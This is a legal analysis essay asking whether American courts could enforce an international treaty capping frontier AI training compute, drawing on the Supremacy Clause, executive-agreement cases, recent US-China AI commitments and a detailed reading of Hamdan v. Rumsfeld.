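# Could American courts enforce a treaty on frontier AI training? Hamdan v. Rumsfeld and the need for an implementing statute

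## International agreements and American courts: the background

International agreements are promises between governments. American courts sometimes apply them to decide cases and sometimes leave them to diplomats, depending mostly on the agreement's form, its wording, and whether Congress has passed a statute to carry it out. The law on these agreements developed through cases about debts, tariffs, immigration and prisoners of war. It would matter for artificial intelligence if the United States agreed with other countries to limit the most capable AI systems.

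Suppose the United States joined an international agreement that capped the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. (Training is the stage at which a developer fits a model to data. Computation is a natural thing to cap because the most capable models, called frontier models, tend to need the most of it.) An American company then exceeds the cap. The Justice Department asks a federal judge to stop the training run, or the government chooses not to act and a rival company or a worried citizen sues instead. Can the judge order the company to stop?

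Arms control agreements have mostly not required the President to give orders to private companies. When the United States agreed with the Soviet Union in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, the American missiles belonged to the armed forces, so the President could order their destruction. Frontier models belong to private companies, and a President needs legal authority to give a private company an order. An agreement with a foreign government may or may not supply that authority. This report uses *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) to work out what could. In that case, the Supreme Court held the President to a rule of the Geneva Conventions because a statute had tied presidential power to the law of war.

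### What "binding" can mean

A "binding" AI treaty can mean several things. A treaty is binding between states if a government that breaks it wrongs the other parties under international law. The wronged government's remedies do not involve American courts. It can protest, demand reparation, in some cases suspend its own performance, or go to an international tribunal if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction.

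An agreement is binding as domestic law when it has legal force inside the United States, so that officials must follow it and it overrides conflicting state laws. A court will enforce it at a party's request only if that party also has a right to ask the court for a remedy. A rule can therefore be valid federal law even if only the Justice Department may enforce it.

An international obligation can bind the United States even if private parties cannot enforce it in American courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexican nationals because American authorities had not respected their right to consular help. The US government accepted that the ruling bound the country internationally, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the ruling was not domestic law that Texas courts had to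 apply. Congress can also limit who may enforce an agreement that it has approved. It approved the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) by statute in 2020, but the same statute barred everyone except the federal government from bringing a claim or raising a defence under the agreement. An American manufacturer that loses business because a federal agency breaches the USMCA therefore cannot sue under it.

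So a company that exceeded a training cap could put the United States in breach of its treaty obligations to China even if federal courts dismissed every lawsuit over the violation.

### The Supremacy Clause

Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, "the supreme Law of the Land" consists of the Constitution itself, federal statutes, and treaties made "under the Authority of the United States". State judges have to follow all three.

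The framers were reacting to the states' violations of the 1783 peace treaty with Britain. The treaty promised that creditors on either side would meet no legal obstacle in collecting their debts, but several states kept obstructing British creditors. One such dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Ware v. Hylton* (1796). During the war, Virginia had let its citizens pay what they owed British merchants into a state loan office, in depreciated paper money, and treat the debt as settled. The Court held that the treaty overrode the Virginia law and that the debtor still owed the creditor, even though Congress had passed no statute to implement the treaty's promise about debts. In Britain, by contrast, a treaty generally changes domestic law only when Parliament legislates.

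*Ware* is the best evidence that an American court can enforce a treaty without an implementing statute, but it does not show that this is true of every treaty. Since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which take effect as domestic law on ratification, from treaties that require Congress to act first. Much of the later argument about an AI treaty depends on which kind it would be.

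The Constitution also outranks any treaty. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the government relied on an agreement with Britain to court-martial an American civilian for killing her husband, an Air Force sergeant, on a base in England. The Supreme Court upheld a federal court's order freeing her, and a plurality of the justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from constitutional limits. Inspections of private data centres under an AI agreement would therefore still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment's rules on searches.

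### Four forms of agreement

The Supremacy Clause mentions only "Treaties", and the Constitution prescribes one way to make them. In practice, the United States has four ways to make international commitments, and it makes the great majority of its modern agreements without sending them to the Senate as treaties.

| Form | How the United States makes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article II treaty | The President ratifies it after two thirds of the senators present consent | The 1949 Geneva Conventions, ratified in 1955 |
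| Congressional-executive agreement | Congress authorises or approves it by an ordinary statute | The USMCA, approved in 2020 |
| Sole executive agreement | The President makes it on presidential authority alone | The 1933 exchange of letters with the Soviet Union on recognition and claims |
| Political commitment | Officials agree to it without intending any legal obligation | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

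The vocabulary is confusing because international law uses "treaty" for all of these except the political commitment. A sole executive agreement binds the United States internationally just as much as an agreement the Senate voted on, but the types differ in their effect under American law.

American courts can enforce an Article II treaty directly, as they did the peace treaty in *Ware*, provided that it is self-executing. Senate approval is politically difficult, however, because it takes 67 votes if every senator is present.

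A congressional-executive agreement needs only majorities in both houses, and its force in domestic law comes from the underlying statute. This is often the most convenient form for a court, because Congress can settle who may sue, what the penalty is and which agency is in charge in the same bill that approves the agreement. Congress can also settle these questions restrictively, as it did for the USMCA. In another version, Congress authorises a class of agreements in advance and never votes on the particular text. A court would then have to decide how much the earlier statute authorised.

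A court cannot enforce a political commitment, because it is not legally binding. The State Department told Congress in 2015 that the Iran deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. When President Trump withdrew in 2018, the deal itself gave no one a claim in an American court. But a non-binding promise can still work fairly well if the President already has the statutory power to keep it. The Iran deal had large effects in the United States while it lasted, because existing sanctions statutes let the President waive penalties, and President Obama used those waivers to carry out the American commitments.

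### What a President can do alone

If two leaders negotiated an AI agreement in a hurry, it could easily take the form of a sole executive agreement. The Supreme Court has given such agreements legal force in domestic cases, nearly all of them about settling old claims for money.

*United States v. Belmont* (1937) concerned a deposit that a Russian metal company had placed with a New York banker before the revolution. The Soviet government nationalised the company in 1918. When President Roosevelt recognised that government in 1933, the two sides exchanged letters in which the Soviets assigned their claims to such assets to the United States. The United States then sued the banker's executors for the deposit. The lower courts dismissed the case because confiscation was against New York's public policy. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the President had authority to make the agreement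 without the Senate's consent and that state policy could not override it.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. To free the hostages, President Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an arbitral tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was owed more than $3 million for studies of a nuclear power site in Iran and had obtained a court order attaching Iranian bank assets. The Court let the government cancel that attachment and suspend the company's lawsuit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorised the cancellation. No statute directly authorised the suspension, so the Court relied on a long history of Presidents settling claims while Congress accepted the practice. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and that they were not recognising an unlimited presidential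 power to settle claims.

The Supreme Court went furthest in letting executive agreements override state law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect on them. President Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany to channel such claims through a German foundation. The agreement did not expressly displace state disclosure laws, but the Court held 5–4 that California's law was preempted because it interfered with the policy behind the agreement. Justice Ginsburg dissented, objecting to striking down a state law when no executive agreement contained any disapproval of such laws.

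The Court read the claims cases narrowly in *Medellín*. President George W. Bush had tried to make state courts comply with the international ruling on the Mexican prisoners, and the government cited those cases in support. The Court replied that they concerned only the settlement of civil claims and rested on a practice that Congress had known about and accepted for generations. Presidents have no comparable history of limiting what American companies may compute.

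A less famous case is closer to the AI scenario. In 1948 the United States and Canada agreed by an exchange of notes that Canadian seed potatoes would be exported to the United States only for planting, so that they would not undercut American farmers in the market for table potatoes. Guy W. Capps, Inc., a Virginia importer, assured a Canadian exporter that its potatoes would be used for planting, but they went to a grocery chain. The United States sued the importer for damages and lost in the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in 1953. The court held that the agreement was void because the President had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for restricting farm imports. It also held that the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress, and that the President cannot take it over by making executive agreements and then suing to enforce them.

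In *Capps*, the executive branch sued a private company that it accused of defeating an agreement between two governments, and it lost. The precedent is limited, because the Supreme Court affirmed in 1955 on a different ground, that the importer had not broken its contract. The appeals court's broader reasoning therefore binds only the federal courts of the Fourth Circuit, which include those in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres. The agreement in *Capps* also conflicted with a statute, whereas Congress might not have legislated on the subject of an AI agreement. Still, if a President capped training by a sole executive agreement and then sued a developer, the claims cases would not clearly support the suit. The agreement would probably work better as a defence against state law, which is how the insurers used an executive agreement in *Garamendi*.

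### When a statute and a treaty conflict

The Supremacy Clause gives treaties and federal statutes equal rank but contains no rule for conflicts between them. In the 1880s, the Supreme Court adopted the last-in-time rule, under which courts apply whichever came later.

The harshest example of a statute overriding a treaty is *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889). Chae, a Chinese labourer, had lived in San Francisco for twelve years when he left to visit China in 1887. He carried a certificate that entitled him to come back, and treaties with China protected his return. On 1 October 1888, while he was sailing home, Congress cancelled all such certificates. His ship arrived a week later and officials refused to let him land. The Court accepted that the new statute contravened the treaties but upheld it, and left China's complaint to diplomacy.

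A later treaty can also override an earlier statute, though judges find a conflict only when it is clear. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Coast Guard had boarded the *Mazel Tov*, a British boat carrying liquor during Prohibition, eleven and a half miles off Massachusetts. A 1922 statute allowed boarding within twelve miles, but a 1924 treaty with Britain allowed it only within an hour's sailing of the coast, about ten miles for this slow boat. The Court held that the treaty had displaced the older statute for British vessels. Congress had re-enacted the statute in 1930 without clearly signaling that it meant to override the treaty, so the treaty still controlled.

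A later rule can displace an earlier one only if both are domestic law. A treaty with no domestic force of its own therefore cannot displace a statute, even an older one. The reasoning in the Capps case suggests that a sole executive agreement cannot either.

The later statute changes the outcome in an American court, but the United States remains bound by its promise to the other country. In 1971 Congress required the executive branch to allow imports of chrome from Rhodesia, despite a United Nations embargo that the United States was bound to observe under the UN Charter. Opponents sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the statute put the country in violation of its treaty obligations, but ruled that Congress had the power to do this and that the courts could not provide a remedy. Similarly, if a future Congress clearly authorised training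 above the cap in an AI treaty, American judges would follow the statute, and China would be entitled to treat the United States as having broken the treaty.

### What the United States has promised on AI

None of these problems has yet arisen for AI training, because the United States has promised so little. It made its most concrete commitments during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when it agreed with China to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Trump administration calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after its preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other.

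The governments announced this in separate statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements nearly match, but the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November, and the Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". Neither passage on AI requires the governments to report any particular event. The governments did plan to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Just before the talks, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a remark relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

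To decide whether a document is a legally binding agreement, the State Department looks mainly at whether the parties intended to be bound and whether the terms are specific enough to hold the parties to. Judging by their published wording, the dialogue and the channel look like political commitments. The two governments could make them binding without much trouble. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which people have compared the new channel, rested on a memorandum that the two governments signed in 1963 as a binding executive agreement. Even a binding version of the AI channel would impose duties only on the two governments, not on developers. The dialogue's aims, as described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), were similarly modest: to prevent misunderstandings and to exchange best practices for testing advanced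 models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, these guardrails cannot bind anyone in any of the senses above.

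Bessent described a second understanding the next day. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a difference that would matter a good deal in a legal text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. This is at most another political commitment,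 and it covers the military use of AI but not training.

The one existing treaty relevant here is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but would become a party only by ratifying it, which the Biden administration did not do before leaving office. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump argued against global AI regulation in Shenzhen, so ratification by him would be a surprising reversal. Even if he did ratify it, the answer to this report's question would be the same. The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI. It sets no ceiling on training, and it leaves each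 country considerable freedom in how to deal with private companies.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which news coverage sometimes places alongside these commitments. It is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). No foreign government is a party, so it is not an international agreement, and the Supremacy Clause and the executive-agreement cases do not apply to it. It also creates no legally binding rules in the United States, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it "morally binding", which seems accurate. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord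 while ignoring it might face a deception case under ordinary consumer protection law, but that case would concern the false statement, not the size of the company's training runs.

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the AI models that American companies may train. The non-binding commitments do not limit training either.

### Calls for a formal agreement

The day before the September summit talks, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump asking him to pursue a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators also wanted the governments to work out technical ways of checking compliance, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. A few days earlier, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera,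 had led a milder letter calling for sustained dialogue on AI risks. Outside government, several groups have gone further and published complete draft treaties.

A formal agreement with verification could take any of the four forms, including the non-binding one, and it is unclear from the account of the letter which one the senators had in mind. Their number matters to the choice, because a treaty needs 67 votes when the full Senate votes. There are only seventeen of them, all from one party.

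The senators cited as their model the nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, which produced two agreements in 1972. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to consent to a treaty limiting missile defences, and both houses of Congress passed a joint resolution approving an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both agreements bound the United States to the Soviet Union, so a two-thirds Senate vote is not the only way to approve a binding international agreement. Neither agreement needed a rule that a judge could apply to a private company, because the missiles belonged to the two governments.

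## How Hamdan used a statute to apply Common Article 3

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a prisoner used a treaty rule to challenge the court that was about to try him. Militia forces captured Salim Ahmed Hamdan, a Yemeni, during the fighting in Afghanistan in November 2001 and turned him over to the American military, which took him to its base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba the following June. President George W. Bush had already ordered military commissions to try foreigners he had reason to believe belonged to al Qaeda or had taken part in terrorism. A military commission is a wartime court of officers, separate from the courts-martial that try American soldiers.

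Justice John Paul Stevens (2006) recounted in the Court's opinion in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that prosecutors charged Hamdan with one count of conspiring with members of al Qaeda to attack civilians and commit other crimes between 1996 and November 2001. They alleged that he had worked as Osama bin Laden's driver and bodyguard, transported weapons, driven bin Laden to training camps and press conferences, and received weapons training. They did not allege that he had commanded anyone or helped to plan an attack. Hamdan accepted that an ordinary court-martial could try him and objected only to trial by military commission.

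Hamdan had good reason to object to the commission's rules. The presiding officer could close any part of the trial to him and his civilian lawyer, for instance to protect classified information, and could forbid his military lawyer to tell him what happened. The commission could therefore convict him on evidence he had never seen. It could also admit anything that a reasonable person would find probative, including unsworn statements. In the book chapter *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2007) noted that lawyers generally read this standard as allowing testimony obtained through coercion or even torture. Four days before the Supreme Court heard the case, the Pentagon barred statements shown to result from torture, but not other coerced statements.

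In November 2004 a federal district judge granted Hamdan a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional order for challenging unlawful custody, and halted the commission. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* in July 2005. All three judges agreed that Hamdan could not enforce the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, in an American court. Two of them also thought that the Conventions did not cover the conflict with al Qaeda. One of the two was John Roberts, who became Chief Justice that September and took no part in the Supreme Court's review of the case, leaving eight justices to decide it.

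The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Hamdan in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). The ruling stopped Hamdan's trial but did not free him, because he had not challenged the government's power to detain him until the fighting ended.

The Court gave two separate grounds. One was Article 36(b) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the statute that governs military courts. Article 36(b) requires the President's procedural rules to be "uniform insofar as practicable", which the majority took to mean that commissions must follow the rules for courts-martial unless that is impracticable. Bush had determined that using the rules of ordinary federal criminal trials was impracticable, but he had made no such determination about the rules for courts-martial, and the majority found nothing in the record to support one.

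Hamdan would have won on the Article 36(b) ground even if the United States had never joined the Geneva Conventions. But when a court rests its judgment on two independent grounds, later courts treat both as binding, so the treaty ground is also a holding.

### The argument step by step

The treaty ground rests on Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and sets minimum protections in armed conflicts that are not between states. The reasoning runs as follows:

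1. A military commission can try a prisoner only if the President has legal authority to convene it.
2. Article 21 of the UCMJ, read in the light of *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), supplies that authority only on condition that the President complies with the law of war.
3. Common Article 3 is part of the law of war.
4. Common Article 3 covers the conflict with al Qaeda in Afghanistan.
5. Common Article 3 forbids passing sentence without a judgment by a "regularly constituted court", and Hamdan's commission was not one.
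6. The commission therefore had no authority to try him.

Justice Samuel Alito described the majority's reasoning in nearly the same way in his dissent, so the justices disagreed about whether the premises were true, not about whether the conclusion followed from them.

Military commissions need the authority described in premise 1 because neither the Constitution nor any statute created them. General Winfield Scott set up the first ones under that name in occupied Mexico in 1847, because courts-martial had almost no power to try anyone outside the American forces. The majority held that military need alone cannot justify a criminal court, and that the authority has to come from the wartime powers of the President and Congress. It left open whether a President could ever convene a commission without Congress, because it thought *Quirin* had already found congressional approval in a statute.

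That statute was Article 15 of the Articles of War, which Congress enacted in 1916 and re-enacted as Article 21 of the UCMJ in 1950. It provides that the sections giving courts-martial jurisdiction do not take away military commissions' jurisdiction over "offenders or offenses" under a statute or the law of war. It is an awkward foundation because it reads like a savings clause, a provision that keeps a new law from accidentally abolishing something old.

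*Quirin* concerned German saboteurs who landed in the United States in 1942, buried their uniforms and went on in civilian clothes. After their capture, President Roosevelt had a military commission try them. The Supreme Court held that Congress had authorised such trials through Article 15. It then examined whether the saboteurs' conduct violated the law of war, and found that it did. The *Hamdan* majority called the finding of congressional authorisation "controversial" but did not revisit it, and relied mainly on the second part of the opinion. It reasoned that if the Court in 1942 had to check the law of war even after finding that Congress had approved commissions, Congress must have approved them subject to that law.

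The law of war consists of treaties on armed conflict and customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal duty. The majority said only briefly that the Geneva Conventions are part of the law of war, because the government did not dispute it.

The government disputed whether Common Article 3 applied. The article covers an "armed conflict not of an international character" in the territory of a party to the Conventions. In 2002 Bush had accepted the Justice Department's view that the conflict with al Qaeda was international because it took place in several countries. The majority read "international" more literally, to mean between nations. Al Qaeda is not a nation, and Afghanistan, where the fighting took place, is a party to the Conventions, so the article applied. On this reading, the Conventions' full protections apply to wars between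 states, and Common Article 3 sets minimum protections for other conflicts on a party's territory.

To decide whether the commission was "regularly constituted", the majority looked at American practice. The country's regular military courts are courts-martial, which Congress created by statute. A special commission could count as regular only if some practical need explained its differences from them, and the majority found none. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a concurrence, was troubled that the official who set up the commission also chose its presiding officer, who had to be a military lawyer but not a certified military judge. He was also troubled that the same official could decide, mid-trial, legal questions that would end the case, and that the commission could have as few as three members, while a general court-martial normally needs at least five.

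So the Court used domestic law to fill in the treaty's standard. The Common Article 3 ground was close to the Article 36(b) ground, since both depended on unexplained departures from courts-martial. But Kennedy pointed out that Article 36 concerns only procedure, while Common Article 3 also lets a court consider the tribunal's organisation and independence.

Five justices supported every step, but Kennedy declined to join two other parts of Stevens's opinion.

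| Part of the opinion | What it decided | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IV | Article 21 preserves commissions on condition that the President complies with the law of war | 5 |
| V | Conspiracy is not an offence that this kind of commission can try | 4 |
| VI-C | The commission's rules breached Article 36(b) | 5 |
| VI-D-i | The Conventions count through Article 21, whatever rights they give by themselves | 5 |
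| VI-D-ii | Common Article 3 covers the conflict | 5 |
| VI-D-iii | The commission was not a "regularly constituted court" | 5 |
| VI-D-iv | Common Article 3 includes an accused person's right to be present and to know the evidence | 4 |

The parts with four votes do not bind later courts. The holding on Common Article 3 is therefore about how the government set up the tribunal. No majority agreed that the article itself forbids convicting someone on secret evidence.

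### What the Court assumed without deciding

Part VI-D-i matters most for other treaties. The D.C. Circuit had relied on *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), in which 21 Germans challenged their convictions by an American military commission in China. The Supreme Court rejected their claim that the trial had breached the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war. Justice Robert Jackson added in a footnote that enforcing the Convention was a matter for "political and military authorities", and that enemy prisoners could vindicate their rights only through protests by "protecting powers", the neutral states that look after one side's interests in a war.

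Stevens did not overrule the footnote. He assumed that the 1949 Conventions had the same enforcement scheme as the 1929 one, and that this scheme would, "absent some other provision of law", prevent Hamdan from using the Conventions as an independent source of rights. Article 21 was such a provision. Whatever rights the Conventions gave Hamdan were part of the law of war, and compliance with that law was "the condition upon which the authority set forth in Article 21 is granted".

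Stevens did hint that he doubted these assumptions. In footnotes, he cited commentary in which the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote that the drafters in 1949 meant the Conventions mainly to protect individuals, and that a victim should be able to invoke them in national courts. But the Court deliberately did not decide whether the Geneva Conventions are enforceable in American courts by themselves, so *Hamdan* should not be cited as holding that they are.

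The difference would have mattered if Hamdan had instead argued that he was a prisoner of war and that the camp was breaching the Third Geneva Convention's rules on sending letters home. Article 21 limits who can face a military commission and does not cover mail. To win, he would have needed either an independent right to enforce the Convention, which the Court assumed, without deciding, that he lacked, or another statute that made the camp's authority depend on the Convention.

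Hamdan also needed a way to bring his case to court, and the habeas corpus statute gave him one. The Justice Department objected in its *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* brief that this statute only gives courts jurisdiction and does not make treaties enforceable. The objection did not matter under the majority's reasoning, because Hamdan used habeas corpus only to bring the case and won because the President had exceeded a power that Congress had limited.

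### Kennedy's fifth vote

If Kennedy had voted the other way, the Court would have split 4–4 and the appeals court's ruling against Hamdan would have stood. His concurrence is therefore a good guide to how far the decision goes, and he treated the case as one about statutes.

Kennedy applied the framework Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Under it, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, and weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress. Kennedy put Bush's commission in the weakest category because Congress had legislated on military courts in detail and, in his view, the commission exceeded the limits set by Articles 21 and 36.

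A President can still win in the weakest category if the Constitution gives the power in question to the President alone. Stevens noted in a footnote that a President may not disregard limits that Congress has properly placed on his war powers, and that the government did not argue otherwise. If the government had argued that the power belonged to the President alone, the Court might have had to decide a much harder case.

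Kennedy wrote that the requirement of a regularly constituted court controlled the outcome, "if for no other reason" because Congress had made commissions conform to the law of war. He concluded that "domestic statutes control this case" and that Congress could change them. Formally, he wrote these words only for himself, because they come in the introduction to his concurrence and the three other justices joined only its two main parts. But the same four justices agreed with a short opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote that nothing prevented the President from asking Congress for the authority he lacked. Bush did ask, and within four months Congress had passed the Military Commissions Act of 2006.

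Hathaway fairly described the case as an example of a country's own courts and political institutions holding its government to its treaties when no outside body can. She also wrote that the strength of this mechanism depends on whether domestic law makes the commitment binding. That condition mattered in Kennedy's opinion, which gave the treaty effect because a statute pointed to it.

### Justice Thomas's objections

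Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent on the treaty ground. Justices Antonin Scalia and Alito joined his argument that the Conventions are unenforceable.

Thomas thought that *Eisentrager* settled the matter. Stevens had treated the footnote as a stray remark, but Thomas argued that it was an alternative holding, and as binding as any other. (By the same principle, the Common Article 3 ground in *Hamdan* is binding even if Article 36(b) was enough to decide the case.) Thomas added that the commission in *Eisentrager* had also rested on Article 15, the predecessor of Article 21, so if a reference to the law of war made the Geneva rules enforceable, the German prisoners should have been able to use it too.

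Kennedy replied that the Court in *Eisentrager* had considered, on the merits, whether breaches of the 1929 Convention deprived the commission of jurisdiction. So had the Court in *In re Yamashita* (1946). Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general who had commanded in the Philippines, argued that his trial breached the same Convention and that the commission therefore had no authority to try him. The Court rejected the argument because it read the Convention's trial rules as covering only crimes that prisoners commit in captivity. It did not reject the argument on the ground that only diplomats could raise it.

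These precedents support Hamdan's position, but less than Kennedy suggested. The prisoners lost both cases, so the Court never had to decide what would follow from a proven breach. Thomas conceded that *Eisentrager* had not specifically considered the majority's reading of Article 21. The footnote therefore permits the result in *Hamdan*, but the older cases do not require it.

Thomas next objected that Article 21 authorises commissions but does not make unenforceable parts of the law of war enforceable. The Justice Department had made the same argument, comparing Article 21 with the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), which lets foreigners bring certain claims under the "law of nations". In *Sosa*, the Court had held that the statute gave courts jurisdiction but did not itself create a right to sue.

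The comparison with *Sosa* is weak, because the plaintiff in that case wanted damages and needed a legal right to them, whereas Hamdan was resisting a trial. Suppose Congress authorised harbour officials to detain any ship that the international law of the sea allows them to detain, and an official detained a ship which that law protects. The owner could argue that the official had no power to act, because Congress never granted a power to detain that ship. The owner would not need a right to sue under a law-of-the-sea treaty to make this argument. The treaty would be relevant only because it helps to define the limits of the power Congress granted.

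The harder problem is whether Article 21 grants anything. If it is only a savings clause, it neither grants authority nor sets a condition. Thomas argued that nothing in its wording suggested it was the limit of what Congress had authorised. He also saw support for the commission in the resolution Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, which authorised the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force".

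The majority answered that nothing in the resolution suggested a change to Article 21. It also pointed out that the Court in *Quirin* had relied on Article 15 even though war had been formally declared. This was a strong answer to a government that kept invoking *Quirin*. The government wanted to use the part of that decision that treated a savings clause as an authorisation, without the part in which the Court checked the law of war. It would be a weaker answer to someone who thought that *Quirin* had misread the statute.

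Dehn's (2018) *Why a President Cannot Authorize the Military to Violate (Most of) the Law...* offers the majority some further support. It examines the neighbouring Article 18 of the UCMJ, which lets courts-martial try anyone whom the law of war subjects to trial by a military tribunal. Dehn argues that this jurisdictional provision makes most violations of the law of war punishable under American law, and that a President cannot override it because Congress has the power to regulate the armed forces. If that is right, it would not be unusual for a jurisdictional clause to constrain a President. But Dehn's argument is mainly about crimes that a court-martial can punish, so it does not settle whether a badly organised tribunal loses its power to try people.

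Thomas also thought the majority's argument "too clever by half" because it applied the Conventions' rules on trials but not their rules on enforcement. Both are part of the law of war, he argued, so if Article 21 imports that law, it must also import the principle that governments enforce the Conventions through diplomacy.

None of the opinions answers this question directly, but the majority's reasoning implies an answer. The majority read Article 21 as making the President's authority depend on compliance with the law of war. A commission that breaches Common Article 3 does not comply, regardless of who is entitled to complain about the breach.

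A second reply to Thomas is that the Conventions' system of protecting powers is designed for wars between states, each of which can ask a neutral government to look after its captured soldiers. Common Article 3 applies to other conflicts and provides only that an impartial humanitarian body such as the Red Cross may offer its services. Al Qaeda had no protecting power, so the exclusive diplomatic scheme that Thomas wanted to apply would have done little for a prisoner in Hamdan's position. Yemen could have protested, but it could have done that without the Conventions.

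Thomas's strongest argument relied on the words "offenders or offenses" in Article 21, which preserves the jurisdiction of commissions over certain people and certain crimes. Common Article 3, as the majority applied it, concerns the tribunal. On this reading, a court could use Article 21 to decide whether a commission can try someone like Hamdan or a crime like conspiracy, but not whether the commission was regularly constituted. *Quirin* fits this narrower reading, because the part of the law of war that the Court examined there concerned the saboteurs' offence.

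Kennedy answered that if a commission is itself illegal under the law of war, no one can be tried "by the law of war" before it. The wording allows this reading, but it is more natural to read Article 21 as referring to military commissions in general, in which case the flaws of a particular commission seem irrelevant. *Yamashita* is the best support for Kennedy, since the Court was willing in that case to ask whether a breach of trial rules removed a commission's authority. Even so, the step from "this offender may not be tried by commissions" to "this commission may not try anyone" is the least secure part of the majority's argument.

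The dissenters also attacked the last two premises. Thomas thought that "not of an international character" was ambiguous and that courts should defer to a President's reasonable reading of an ambiguous treaty, especially during a war. Alito argued that a court is "regularly constituted" if the government set it up in accordance with domestic law, whether or not it resembles a court-martial. He pointed out that municipal and federal courts differ greatly, yet both are regularly constituted. If some of the commission's procedures were unlawful, he argued, judges should forbid those procedures and let the commission continue. Both dissenters' arguments are about what Common Article 3 means, so a court could accept either and still agree that Article 21 makes the law of war a condition of the President's authority.

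### Changing the facts

Suppose first that neither Article 21 nor Article 36(b) had existed, since Hamdan would have won under Article 36(b) if only Article 21 were missing. Removing Article 21 would have eliminated both the condition Hamdan relied on and Bush's clearest source of authority. If the courts had found no other authority, Hamdan would have won without relying on the Geneva Conventions. If they had found it in the resolution on the use of force or in the President's constitutional powers, Hamdan would have had no statutory condition to invoke. He would have had to show that Common Article 3 bound the President by itself, the argument he had lost in the D.C. Circuit.

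Hamdan would still have one argument, that the resolution did not authorise commissions that breach Geneva. Under the *Charming Betsy* canon, named after an 1804 case, American courts try to read ambiguous statutes so that they do not conflict with international law. But in a 2005 article quoted by Dehn, the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith argued that the canon shows at most that Congress did not authorise a violation, not that it prohibited one. A President with independent constitutional power might not need authorisation. This problem did not arise in *Hamdan* because the majority treated Article 21 as a limit on the President's power.

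A statute that expressly let the President use any procedures he liked would have been worse for Hamdan than no statute. Under the last-in-time rule, a clear statute passed after 1955 would have overridden Common Article 3 in American courts, even if the article had been domestic law.

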